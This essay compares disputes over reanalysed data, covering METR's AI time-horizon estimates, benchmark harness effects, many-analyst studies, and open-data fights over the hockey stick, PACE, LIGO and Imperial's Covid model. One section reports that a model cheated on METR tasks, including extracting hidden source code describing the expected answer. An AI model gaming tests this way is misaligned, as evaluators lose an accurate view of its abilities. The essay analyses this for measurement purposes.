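Even experts who agree on the data can disagree about what an 80% horizon is. A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The horizon can then be the length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The second standard is harder to meet because very hard tasks pull the average success rate down. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the first definition gave about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

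The writer first assumed that METR was using the definition based on average difficulty. METR's researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task definition, because it fits easy and hard tasks together. The writer withdrew the claim but thought that METR's figure matched neither definition. Like the writer, a statistician who works with METR preferred the random-task definition, but he or she built a different Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the writer's analysis had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for differences in difficulty. Their estimates still differed by at least a factor of ten or so, although they used the same definition and much the same data.

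The same reanalysis found that the data cannot show whether the growth in horizons is speeding up. Steady exponential growth and accelerating growth fitted the past almost equally well. The average forecast date for reaching a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 under steady growth and November 2027 under accelerating growth. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. Another curve, with an upper limit, fitted about as well and almost never reached either horizon. A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023, which fit an accelerating trend poorly. The writer added them and found little change.

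Analysts agree much more about recent growth. The Bayesian reanalysis gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure for the period since 2023. guyko81 tried other curves in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* and got 121 to 130 days (about 4.0 to 4.3 months). This suggests that the type of curve has little effect on the trend. All these analysts used the same tasks and human times, so their agreement doesn't show whether those are sound.

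In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long its tasks take humans. METR had about three successful human attempts per task in its main software set, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that most of them would have earned more by working slowly. In a separate comparison on METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. METR's confidence intervals also treat the human times as exact.

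METR accepts part of this criticism. Its page on time horizons says the human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does it at work. Readers told Witkin that if all the times are wrong by the same factor, the horizons change but the doubling time does not. Witkin answers that the errors may vary with task length. A two-second task can hardly get shorter, but a specialist might finish an eight-hour task in one hour, and true growth would then be slower. METR's note on limitations argues that even errors that vary with length would change the doubling time little, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But the note accepts a colleague's point that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight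 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured times.

No reanalysis can settle this, because the files contain only the times METR collected. Someone would have to recruit other people, pay them differently and time them on the same tasks. METR keeps most of the tasks private to prevent contamination, so it would have to take part.

Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks in the original software set carry some risk of contamination. METR's comparison of public and private tasks only partly addresses this concern, because it counts just 15% of tasks as public. When abstractapplic applied a stricter filter and restored the short tasks, the predicted date moved by only about half a year, though the margin of error was wide.

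In replies to readers on Transformer, Witkin said that people should not change their views at all because of METR's graph, except perhaps to accept that AI is improving at software engineering. That seems too strong. Even if the longest tasks take an expert one eighteenth of the listed time and the shortest are listed correctly, the best models' horizons would still have doubled about nine times since 2019, instead of thirteen. But Witkin's criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact horizon of any one model.

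### The same model under different rules

Scoring rules can affect a result more than statistical choices do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

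Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives credit for a different skill. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. An outsider with the per-run data could recalculate all three figures if the cheating runs were marked, but would still have to choose which figure to use.

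METR's review of AI repairs from Epoch's SWE-bench runs also changed the scoring rule, from automatic checks to the judgement of software maintainers. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) drew on four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Those three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks, and maintainers of the other nine may have different standards.

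Changing the harness changes the runs, so nobody can work out the new score by reanalysing the old data. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules as it plays. The nonprofit ARC Prize uses the same deliberately simple harness for every developer's models. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

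OpenAI argues that its settings are the ones people use in its products. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize then ran its own test of the idea. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that uses the developer's own memory features. Those two scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

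ARC Prize regards the two scores as measuring different things. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and the other measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. Many people ignored the labels and compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison in its coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

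Evidence is mixed on how much the harness affects results on coding tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points, and calls it the biggest single influence on the overall result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the same model's pass rate varied by at most 8 points between harnesses, and almost all the differences could have been chance. But some harnesses used up to 40 times as much text per solved task as others.

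METR's comparisons also found fairly small effects. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, it compared five models on the same tasks. The time horizon of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The margins of error overlapped for all five models, but two did significantly better under Vivaria when METR compared the results task by task. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found no significant difference between those two products and its own harnesses, but said its limit on how much text a model could process may have been too low for the products.

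A harness can also change over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded the one it uses for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Unless Epoch reran the older models, part of any gain in scores since then may come from the upgrade.

### When many teams analyse one dataset

Most of the people who reanalysed METR's data did so because they doubted the results, so they may have disagreed more than typical analysts would. Researchers in other fields have tested how much analysts disagree by recruiting many teams and giving them the same data and question.

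In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams commented on each other's methods before they finished, but their estimates still ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables such as the player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

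Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argued that the results differed because the teams had interpreted the research question differently. Some teams had estimated the overall difference in red cards, and others had tried to isolate the effect of the referee's bias, which requires different control variables. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined the quantity precisely and reanalysed the data, the results fell within a narrow range. The two meanings of an 80% horizon caused a similar problem for METR's critics, although the two Bayesian analysts still disagreed when they used the same definition.

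In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether activity in a particular part of the brain changed with possible gains or losses. No two teams used the same procedure. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant effect. For three others about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

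These yes-or-no answers exaggerated the disagreement. Many teams had produced similar maps of brain activity, but some reached opposite conclusions because they set different thresholds or drew the boundaries of a brain region differently. When the researchers combined the maps, they found considerable agreement about which areas were active. Publishing the intermediate maps as well as the conclusions made this agreement visible.

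Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these studies by number of teams, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*. They asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Immigration significantly reduced support in about a quarter of the teams' statistical models and significantly increased it in about 17%. The rest showed no clear effect. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

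Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across Analysts in Statistical Significance, yet Consistently Small Effects*, took a more favourable view of the same results. Most estimates, whether positive or negative, were close to zero, so a reader who asked whether immigration has a large effect would have received much the same answer from nearly every team.

The 2022 study also concluded that the researchers' prior views explained very little. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024) reanalysed data from the same experiment and reached a different conclusion, even though Breznau had led the first study. It used 71 of the teams, whose members had stated their views on immigration policy before they began. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended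 to find the reverse. Other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

The two conclusions can both be true, because a real average difference between groups can account for only a small part of the variation between individual results. The teams' views were also not randomly assigned, so another factor linked to those views, such as training in a particular discipline, may explain part of the difference.

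## When data were opened to critics in other sciences

Critics in climate science, medicine, physics and epidemic modelling obtained the data or code behind a famous result years ago, so we can see how those disputes turned out. Of the four, only the one about gravitational waves is more or less over.

### Past temperatures and Berkeley Earth

Thermometers covered too little of the world before about 1850 to give a global picture. For earlier periods, climate scientists use proxies, natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies and found that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled slightly for most of a thousand years and then warmed sharply in the twentieth century. People called their graph the hockey stick, and the UN's climate panel featured it prominently in its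 2001 report.

Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick tried to reproduce the graph. Much of the proxy data was on a public server, but the published list of records contained mistakes, which Mann's team corrected in 2004. Mann refused to release his program and told the *Wall Street Journal* that would be giving in to intimidation. He published it in 2005, after the Republican congressman Joe Barton demanded the team's data and methods. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, called Barton's investigation "misguided and illegitimate", according to Encyclopedia.pub. He had the National Research Council appoint a panel of scientists instead.

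McIntyre and McKitrick's best-known criticism concerned a step that condensed large groups of tree-ring records into a few patterns. The method, principal component analysis, gives more weight to records that vary more. Analysts normally measure how far each record departs from its average over the whole period, but Mann's program used the average for the twentieth century alone. Suppose a record stays at 0 for 500 years, then rises to 1 and stays there for 80 years. Its variation (the sum of the squared departures) is about seven times as large when measured from the later average as when measured from the full average. The program therefore favoured records with a late rise. When McIntyre and McKitrick fed it random series with no climate information, the leading pattern nearly always looked like a hockey stick.

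Other researchers agreed that this was a mistake but not that it mattered much. In 2007, Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann reported that they had rebuilt the calculation with their own public code, used the normal averages and got almost the same temperatures. But the hockey-stick pattern fell from first place to fourth, so anyone who kept only the top two patterns, as McIntyre and McKitrick had, would lose it. McIntyre and McKitrick replied that the pattern came mostly from bristlecone pines in the western United States, which may have grown faster for reasons other than warmth. They thought a claim about half the planet should not depend on those trees. The data and code could not settle how many patterns to keep or whether to trust the pines.

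The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) accepted the criticism of the averages but found that the mistake had little effect. The Council's panel had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years and less confidence in reconstructions for 900 to 1600, according to the National Academies' *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006). Both sides claimed support from the report. RealClimate (2006), a blog Mann had helped found, quoted the panel's statement that later studies had supported his basic conclusion. His critics pointed to the lower confidence before 1600 and the panel's advice to avoid trees like bristlecones.

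The National Academies panel also said that such reconstructions were not the primary evidence for human-caused warming. Even if McIntyre and McKitrick had won every point, most of the case for climate policy would therefore have remained.

A second dispute began in November 2009, when someone copied more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and put them online. The unit helps compile one of the main records of modern temperatures. In some of the emails, researchers discussed how to avoid freedom-of-information requests, and the unit's director asked colleagues to delete messages. Another email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring records, which fall after 1960 while thermometer readings rise. For the cover of a 1999 report, researchers had replaced the later tree-ring values with thermometer readings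 without telling readers.

Several inquiries found no fabrication. The most detailed one, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, did not doubt the researchers' honesty but criticised their lack of openness and called the 1999 graph misleading. To test the claim that outsiders could not check the unit's temperature record, Russell's team downloaded public weather-station data, wrote its own program in less than two days and got similar results. The unit still would not share some of the station data it held, and in 2011 Britain's information commissioner ordered the university to release it.

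Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had accepted McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism and had doubts about the thermometer record. In 2010, he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to recalculate land temperatures in a way that addressed critics' objections. The critics said that scientists had selected convenient stations, that cities had grown around the thermometers and warmed them, and that many stations were badly placed. A foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who also funded opponents of climate regulation, provided part of the money.

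Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, had organised volunteers to inspect weather stations. He shared their findings with Muller's team and wrote in March 2011 that he would accept whatever result the project produced, even if it proved him wrong.

In October 2011, the team reported that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the mid-1950s, close to the established groups' figures. It used more than 39,000 stations, several times as many as those groups had. It found that neither urban growth nor bad siting made much difference to the trend. The team put its data and code online. In July 2012, Muller called himself a converted sceptic in the *New York Times* and wrote that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

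Watts rejected the findings. He objected that the team had announced them before peer review and had analysed 60 years of data, when his volunteers' survey was a guide only to the most recent 30. The second objection had some merit, because a station that was badly placed in 2009 might have been well placed in 1955. But his promise to accept the result had included no such conditions. Judith Curry, a climate scientist on Muller's team, thought Muller's argument about the causes of warming was much too simple, and so did some mainstream climate scientists. The station data could show how much the land had warmed, but to explain why, Muller relied mainly on how well the temperature curve matched carbon dioxide levels and volcanic eruptions.

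Researchers now use Berkeley Earth's record alongside the older ones, and public arguments about climate more often concern causes, forecasts and policy than whether the land has warmed. Later reconstructions of past temperatures have also supported the general shape of the hockey stick. *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008) used a much larger set of proxies, and in 2019 the PAGES 2k Consortium, an international group, got similar results from seven statistical methods. The dispute still went to trial in 2024, when a jury in Washington found that two writers had defamed Mann by accusing him of manipulating data.

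### The PACE trial

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME, causes exhaustion that can last for years. PACE was a British trial in which 641 patients with the condition received either specialist care alone or specialist care plus one of three therapies. In graded exercise therapy, patients gradually did more physical activity. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), they worked on their fears about activity and their attention to symptoms. Patients given the third therapy did no better than those who received specialist care alone.

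The researchers reported in 2011 that exercise and CBT were moderately effective. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (2013) reported that 22% of patients had recovered with each therapy, compared with 7% on specialist care alone. Many patients did not believe these results, partly because exercise had made them worse. They also noticed that the researchers had changed the definitions of improvement and recovery since publishing the trial's protocol, or detailed plan, in 2007.

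For years the researchers refused requests for the data, according to Undark's *A Study of Chronic Fatigue Syndrome Therapies Is Debunked (Again)* (2016). Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, used Britain's freedom-of-information law to ask for enough anonymous data to apply the original definitions. The information commissioner ruled in his favour, but Queen Mary University of London, where the lead researcher worked, appealed. A tribunal rejected the appeal in August 2016. In a post copied on the patient forum page *Rethinking the treatment of CFS*, David Tuller, a journalist who later worked on the reanalysis, says the university spent £250,000 on legal fees.

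Matthees and several colleagues published a first analysis on Virology Blog within weeks, in *No ‘Recovery’ in PACE Trial, New Analysis Finds* (2016). Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues published a fuller one in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018). The table compares their figures with the trial's published figures.

| Outcome after one year | CBT | Graded exercise | Specialist care only |
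|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the protocol's definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, by the protocol's definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |

By the protocol's definition, the differences in recovery were small enough to be due to chance. The protocol required a score of at least 85 out of 100 on a physical function questionnaire, but the researchers had lowered this to 60. Patients had needed a score of 65 or less to join the trial, so someone could join with 65, decline to 60 and still pass that part of the test for recovery. People with mild heart failure score 57 on average. A patient could also count as recovered while reporting fatigue on seven of the 11 items in another questionnaire.

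Wilshire and colleagues also object to the timing, because the researchers changed the main measure of improvement several months after they finished collecting data. The researchers have not said exactly when they changed the definition of recovery, and no published evidence shows that the committee overseeing the trial approved that change.

Other criticisms did not require the released data. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the manuals for exercise and CBT told them that the treatment worked, which could have led them to rate their health more favourably. Only one of four more objective measures showed a benefit: after a year, patients in the exercise group could walk about 30 metres further in six minutes than those on specialist care. Neither therapy improved fitness or reduced lost working days or benefit claims. When the researchers surveyed patients again after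 at least two years, the groups no longer differed, even among patients who had received no further therapy.

In a statement published by the Science Media Centre, the PACE researchers said that Wilshire and colleagues had used only part of the data, followed a preliminary analysis plan instead of the final one and ignored other trials with similar results. Their formal reply, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, found no convincing reason to change their conclusions. The researchers had also argued that they chose the new definitions before analysing the results and that the original standard for recovery was too strict.

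Their position on improvement is defensible. Even by the original definition, about twice as many patients improved with either therapy as without, and the difference among the trial's groups was statistically significant. The differences between each therapy and specialist care lost statistical significance only when Wilshire and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, was 0.015 for CBT and 0.010 for exercise. The threshold was 0.008 for the six comparisons in the protocol, or 0.010 for the five in the later plan. But the defence of the recovery figures is weak, because a score low enough to enter the trial is hard to describe as recovery.

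The two sides agreed on the arithmetic. Shortly after learning it would have to release the data, Queen Mary had posted its own calculation of improvement by the original definition, and the percentages matched those of Wilshire and colleagues. The release gave patients figures that the researchers had never published in a journal, but the two sides still disagreed about what recovery means.

In October 2021, NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for England's health service, stopped recommending graded exercise. It said CBT could help people manage their symptoms but was not a cure. It is hard to know how much the released data contributed. NICE rated the evidence for these therapies as low or very low quality, partly because patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. That weakness was already visible in the published papers. Several committee members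 resigned before the guideline was published, and some medical colleges objected to it. In 2023, about 50 researchers, including PACE authors, argued that NICE had misinterpreted the evidence.

### The first gravitational wave

On 14 September 2015, the two detectors of the American observatory LIGO picked up a brief signal that matched the prediction for a collision between two black holes. The signal reached the detector in Livingston, Louisiana, 6.9 milliseconds before the one in Hanford, Washington, about 3,000 kilometres away. In February 2016, LIGO announced the first direct detection of gravitational waves and released 4,096 seconds of data from around the event, along with the data behind the main figure in its paper.

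Detectors this sensitive record a lot of noise, so LIGO had to estimate how often noise alone would produce such a signal at both sites. It shifted one detector's data in time by more than the 10 milliseconds a wave could take to travel between them, so any remaining matches had to be accidental. After many such shifts, LIGO concluded that noise would produce a stronger candidate less than once in 200,000 years (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2019, *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals*). A search that did not assume a particular wave shape gave a rate of once in 8,400 years. This method cannot detect a disturbance on Earth that affects both sites, so LIGO also checked instruments that monitor the surroundings.

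A group at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen used the public data to look for such a shared disturbance. An earlier paper, *Possible associated signal with GW150914 in the LIGO data* (2016), had described a way to search for further signals with the same delay. In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals* (2017), Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues subtracted the predicted wave from each detector's data. If the detectors had only the wave in common, the remaining noise at one site should have been unrelated to the noise at the other. They found that it was strongly correlated, with the same delay of about 7 milliseconds as the signal. They concluded that LIGO had not yet clearly distinguished signal from noise.

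LIGO's scientists rechecked their work, and a group of experts went to Copenhagen to examine the critics' code, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Studies Rescue Gravitational-Wave Signal From the Noise*. Two other groups then published their own analyses.

Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, traced the correlation to LIGO's figure. Somebody had fitted the wave in that figure by eye, as an illustration, so subtracting it left some of the real signal in both sets of data, with the same delay as the signal itself. When Nielsen and colleagues subtracted the best-fitting wave instead, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Noise would produce a correlation as strong as 0.80 about once in 1,000 tries, and one as strong as 0.37 about four times in ten. Duncan Brown, a co-author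 of the paper, told Quanta Magazine that LIGO should have made it clear that parts of the figure were illustrative.

Martin Green and John Moffat, two physicists with no direct ties to LIGO, found problems in the Copenhagen group's method. The group had kept a short piece of Livingston's data fixed and moved Hanford's data past it. When Green and Moffat did the reverse, the correlation disappeared. They also extracted the signals by a new method, described in *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data* (2017), and got waves consistent with LIGO's.

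The Copenhagen group accepted neither answer. Jackson, Liu and Naselsky (2019), in *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates*, objected that the best-fitting wave required one black hole to spin at almost the physical limit, faster than in 99.6% of the other candidate waves from the same analysis. When they refitted that wave to a shorter stretch of data, 60% of the correlation returned. They also correctly pointed out that a lack of correlation does not prove that a wave has the right shape. LIGO had not based its claim on the leftover noise, though noise shared between the detectors would have undermined its estimate of how often noise produces a matching signal by chance.

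Andrew Jackson, who led the Copenhagen group, told Quanta Magazine that the signal might have come from something like a lightning strike in Burkina Faso. Frans Pretorius, a specialist at Princeton who had not worked on any of these analyses, said that by then most physicists had been satisfied with LIGO's result for more than a year.

Later observations made Jackson's explanation much harder to believe. In 2017, dozens of telescopes observed the aftermath of a neutron star collision that the detectors had picked up. According to UBC Magazine's *“Loudest” black hole ever detected, 10 years after Nobel-winning discovery*, LIGO and its partner observatories have now recorded around 300 black hole mergers, including a much clearer signal from a pair similar to the first. *How lonely are the Binary Compact Objects Detected by the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration?* (2026) looked for shared leftover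 noise in several events and found no significant correlation.

### Imperial College's epidemic model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated that up to half a million people in the UK could die of Covid-19 if the government did nothing. Britain went into lockdown a week later. The estimate came from CovidSim, a program that simulates how infection spreads among individuals at home, school and work. The group had developed parts of it for research in 2005 and 2006, and Ferguson described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code.

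The group did not release the code with the report. Programmers from Microsoft and elsewhere helped to tidy it, and the new version went online on 27 April, according to a mailing-list post by Rob (2020), *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*.

Software engineers soon attacked the code. Some found that two runs with the same settings and the same starting number, which should have been identical, could give different results. Engineers quoted in the *Daily Telegraph* called the code "totally unreliable" and a "buggy mess", and a former Google engineer writing under a pseudonym wanted journals to retract every paper based on it. Critics also complained that they still had not seen the version used for Report 9. Imperial's developers replied that the model includes chance by design and that researchers average over many runs. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, thought the complaints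 about programming standards were perhaps justified but did not consider the code fundamentally flawed.

Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then tested whether the released code could reproduce Report 9. He had co-founded CODECHECK, whose reviewers run the code behind scientific papers and certify the results. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. Eglen's results were identical to files Ferguson had supplied from the new code, and most were within 5% of the numbers in Report 9, according to the University of Cambridge. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributed the small differences to changes in the code, the population data and the number of runs.

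This answered the charge that nobody could reproduce the report's results. But Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and a program can give the same wrong answer every time it runs. Eglen's (2020) *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, for another Imperial paper, stated that such a check does not establish whether the original analysis is correct. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* nevertheless claimed that the check had confirmed the code's "quality" as well as its reproducibility.

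Other researchers used the code to examine the model's assumptions. In *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, a team in Edinburgh reproduced the March predictions and found that the model would have forecast the epidemic well if Ferguson's group had assumed that each infected person initially passed the virus to more people. The group had therefore underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, while many critics of lockdown had accused it of exaggerating. In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues reported that the model had 940 adjustable inputs, 19 of which mattered most, and that modest uncertainty about those 19 produced much greater uncertainty about the number of deaths. This sensitivity is a more serious limitation than untidy code, and nobody outside Imperial could have measured it without the release.

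People still argue about the lockdown. No data can show directly how many people would have died without one, because the UK did lock down. In November 2025, the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic cited a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Critics objected to relying on a model for that figure too.

### When requests for data are hostile

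In July 2009, the University of East Anglia received roughly 60 freedom-of-information requests about the Climatic Research Unit, compared with a handful in all of the previous year. McIntyre had invited readers of his blog to ask for the unit's confidentiality agreements with different countries. Each request took staff time, whatever the sender's motive.

The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop argued in *Don't Let Transparency Damage Science* (2016) that such campaigns can harm research. Repeated requests, complaints to employers and personal abuse take up researchers' time and may discourage others from working on the subject. Opponents can also reanalyse the data until an unwelcome result disappears. Lewandowsky and Bishop supported open data in general and suggested warning signs to help distinguish harassment from legitimate criticism. Some signs concerned bad behaviour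 by researchers themselves.

Karen Levy and David Merritt Johns made a related argument about laws in *When Open Data Is a Trojan Horse* (2016). They described how American industries and their political allies had promoted openness rules that would make those industries harder to regulate, such as proposals to stop regulators from relying on health studies whose data are not public. These proposals could exclude a sound study because its patients had been promised confidentiality.

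Opponents of this view reply that an institution can avoid releasing data by calling its critics harassers. Some PACE researchers did report threats and abuse. But when Queen Mary used activists' behaviour as a reason to withhold the data, the tribunal found its account "grossly exaggerated". The only actual evidence was that someone had heckled one of the researchers at a seminar. The tribunal added that if the university shared data only with sympathetic researchers, people could reasonably suspect it of suppressing criticism. King's College London had also rejected as vexatious a request from the psychologist James Coyne for data from another PACE paper, although the journal, *PLOS ONE*, required authors to share their data. In 2017, the journal attached an expression of concern to the paper.

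Both sides have good examples, and a requester's motives don't reliably show whether the criticism is right. McIntyre and Matthees each had strong views about the research they were challenging, and each found a real problem with it. Answering requests takes staff time, but that is a better reason to publish data early than to refuse requests. LIGO put its data online with the announcement, so critics could download the files themselves and LIGO did not have to decide who deserved access. Early publication is harder when the data include patients' records or belong to foreign weather services.

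### Why the LIGO dispute faded

Doubts about the first gravitational wave signal mattered much less once the detectors had recorded hundreds more, even though Jackson had not changed his mind. Another PACE trial would probably not have the same effect, because patients would still know whether they were exercising, and the two sides would still need to agree on a definition of recovery. No later epidemic can show what would have happened in Britain in March 2020.

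Larger reconstructions and another decade of warming persuaded most climate specialists but did not end the public dispute, and climate research has consequences for taxes, energy prices and whole industries. Decisions about treatment and lockdown also affected people's lives directly, whereas hardly anyone outside physics had much to lose if LIGO was wrong. AI evaluations resemble LIGO in that other people can often repeat the test while the model is available. They also resemble PACE, because the results can affect a product launch and the parties may disagree about what counts as success, as with METR's three ways of scoring runs in which a model cheated.

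LIGO was also the only one of the four to release its data promptly and voluntarily. Mann, Queen Mary and Imperial all released material late or under pressure, which gave critics reason to suspect they were hiding something. Earlier release might have reduced that suspicion, but openness doesn't always persuade critics. Muller's team at Berkeley Earth published its data and code, tested the critics' own objections and used Watts's survey, but Watts still rejected the result.

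## When data were given to an agreed reviewer

Some data are too private to publish, and some owners will not give their data to an opponent. In such cases, the two sides can agree on a third party to examine the data and publish its own conclusions. They also need to agree on who will pay for the work, how much of the data the reviewer will see, whether anyone can edit or block the report, and how the data's owners may respond. American air pollution researchers and the medical device company Medtronic made such arrangements, but Roche, which makes the flu drug Tamiflu, and its critics never did.

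### Air pollution and early death

In the 1990s, two American studies linked early death to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. Harvard's Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, it found that people in the most polluted city were 26% more likely to die during the study than those in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society followed 552,138 adults from 1982 to 1989 and found a 17% difference in the risk of death between the most and least polluted of 50 cities.

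In 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these studies when it set a new limit on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress wanted other analysts to have the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society therefore asked an outside body, the Health Effects Institute, to organise a reanalysis. The institute gets about half its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines. Its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the results and how the arrangement worked.

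The institute appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It ruled out anyone who had worked on either study, but not people who had taken a public position on the new limit. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. A separate advisory board included people from the EPA, the oil company Mobil and the car workers' union.

Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts considered whether the best-qualified applicants had done advocacy work on the limit, worked closely with the original authors or helped write the EPA's review of the evidence. They chose a group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

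A written agreement gave Krewski's team complete access to the data. It required the team to keep the data secure, get the original authors' consent before showing them to anyone else, and return or dispose of its copies at the end. The original authors answered technical questions and could publish comments with the report, but took no part in the analysis. The institute presented the team's plan for public comment in April 1998, and a separate panel reviewed the results.

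When the team repeated the original calculations, the difference in deaths was 28% instead of 26% in the Six Cities Study, and 18% instead of 17% in the Cancer Society's study. Auditors compared a sample of the records with the data and found a few mistakes, which did not materially change the results. They could not audit the Cancer Society's air quality figures, so the team assembled a second set from government databases and got essentially the same answer.

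Krewski's team then tested whether something other than fine particles could explain the deaths. Adjusting for exercise, marital status and dust at work made little difference to the link between particles and deaths. But the link weakened when the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, and when it allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link also weakened substantially when the team accounted for the fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The effects of sulphur dioxide and fine particles are hard to separate because the two often come from the same chimneys and the gas forms particles in the air.

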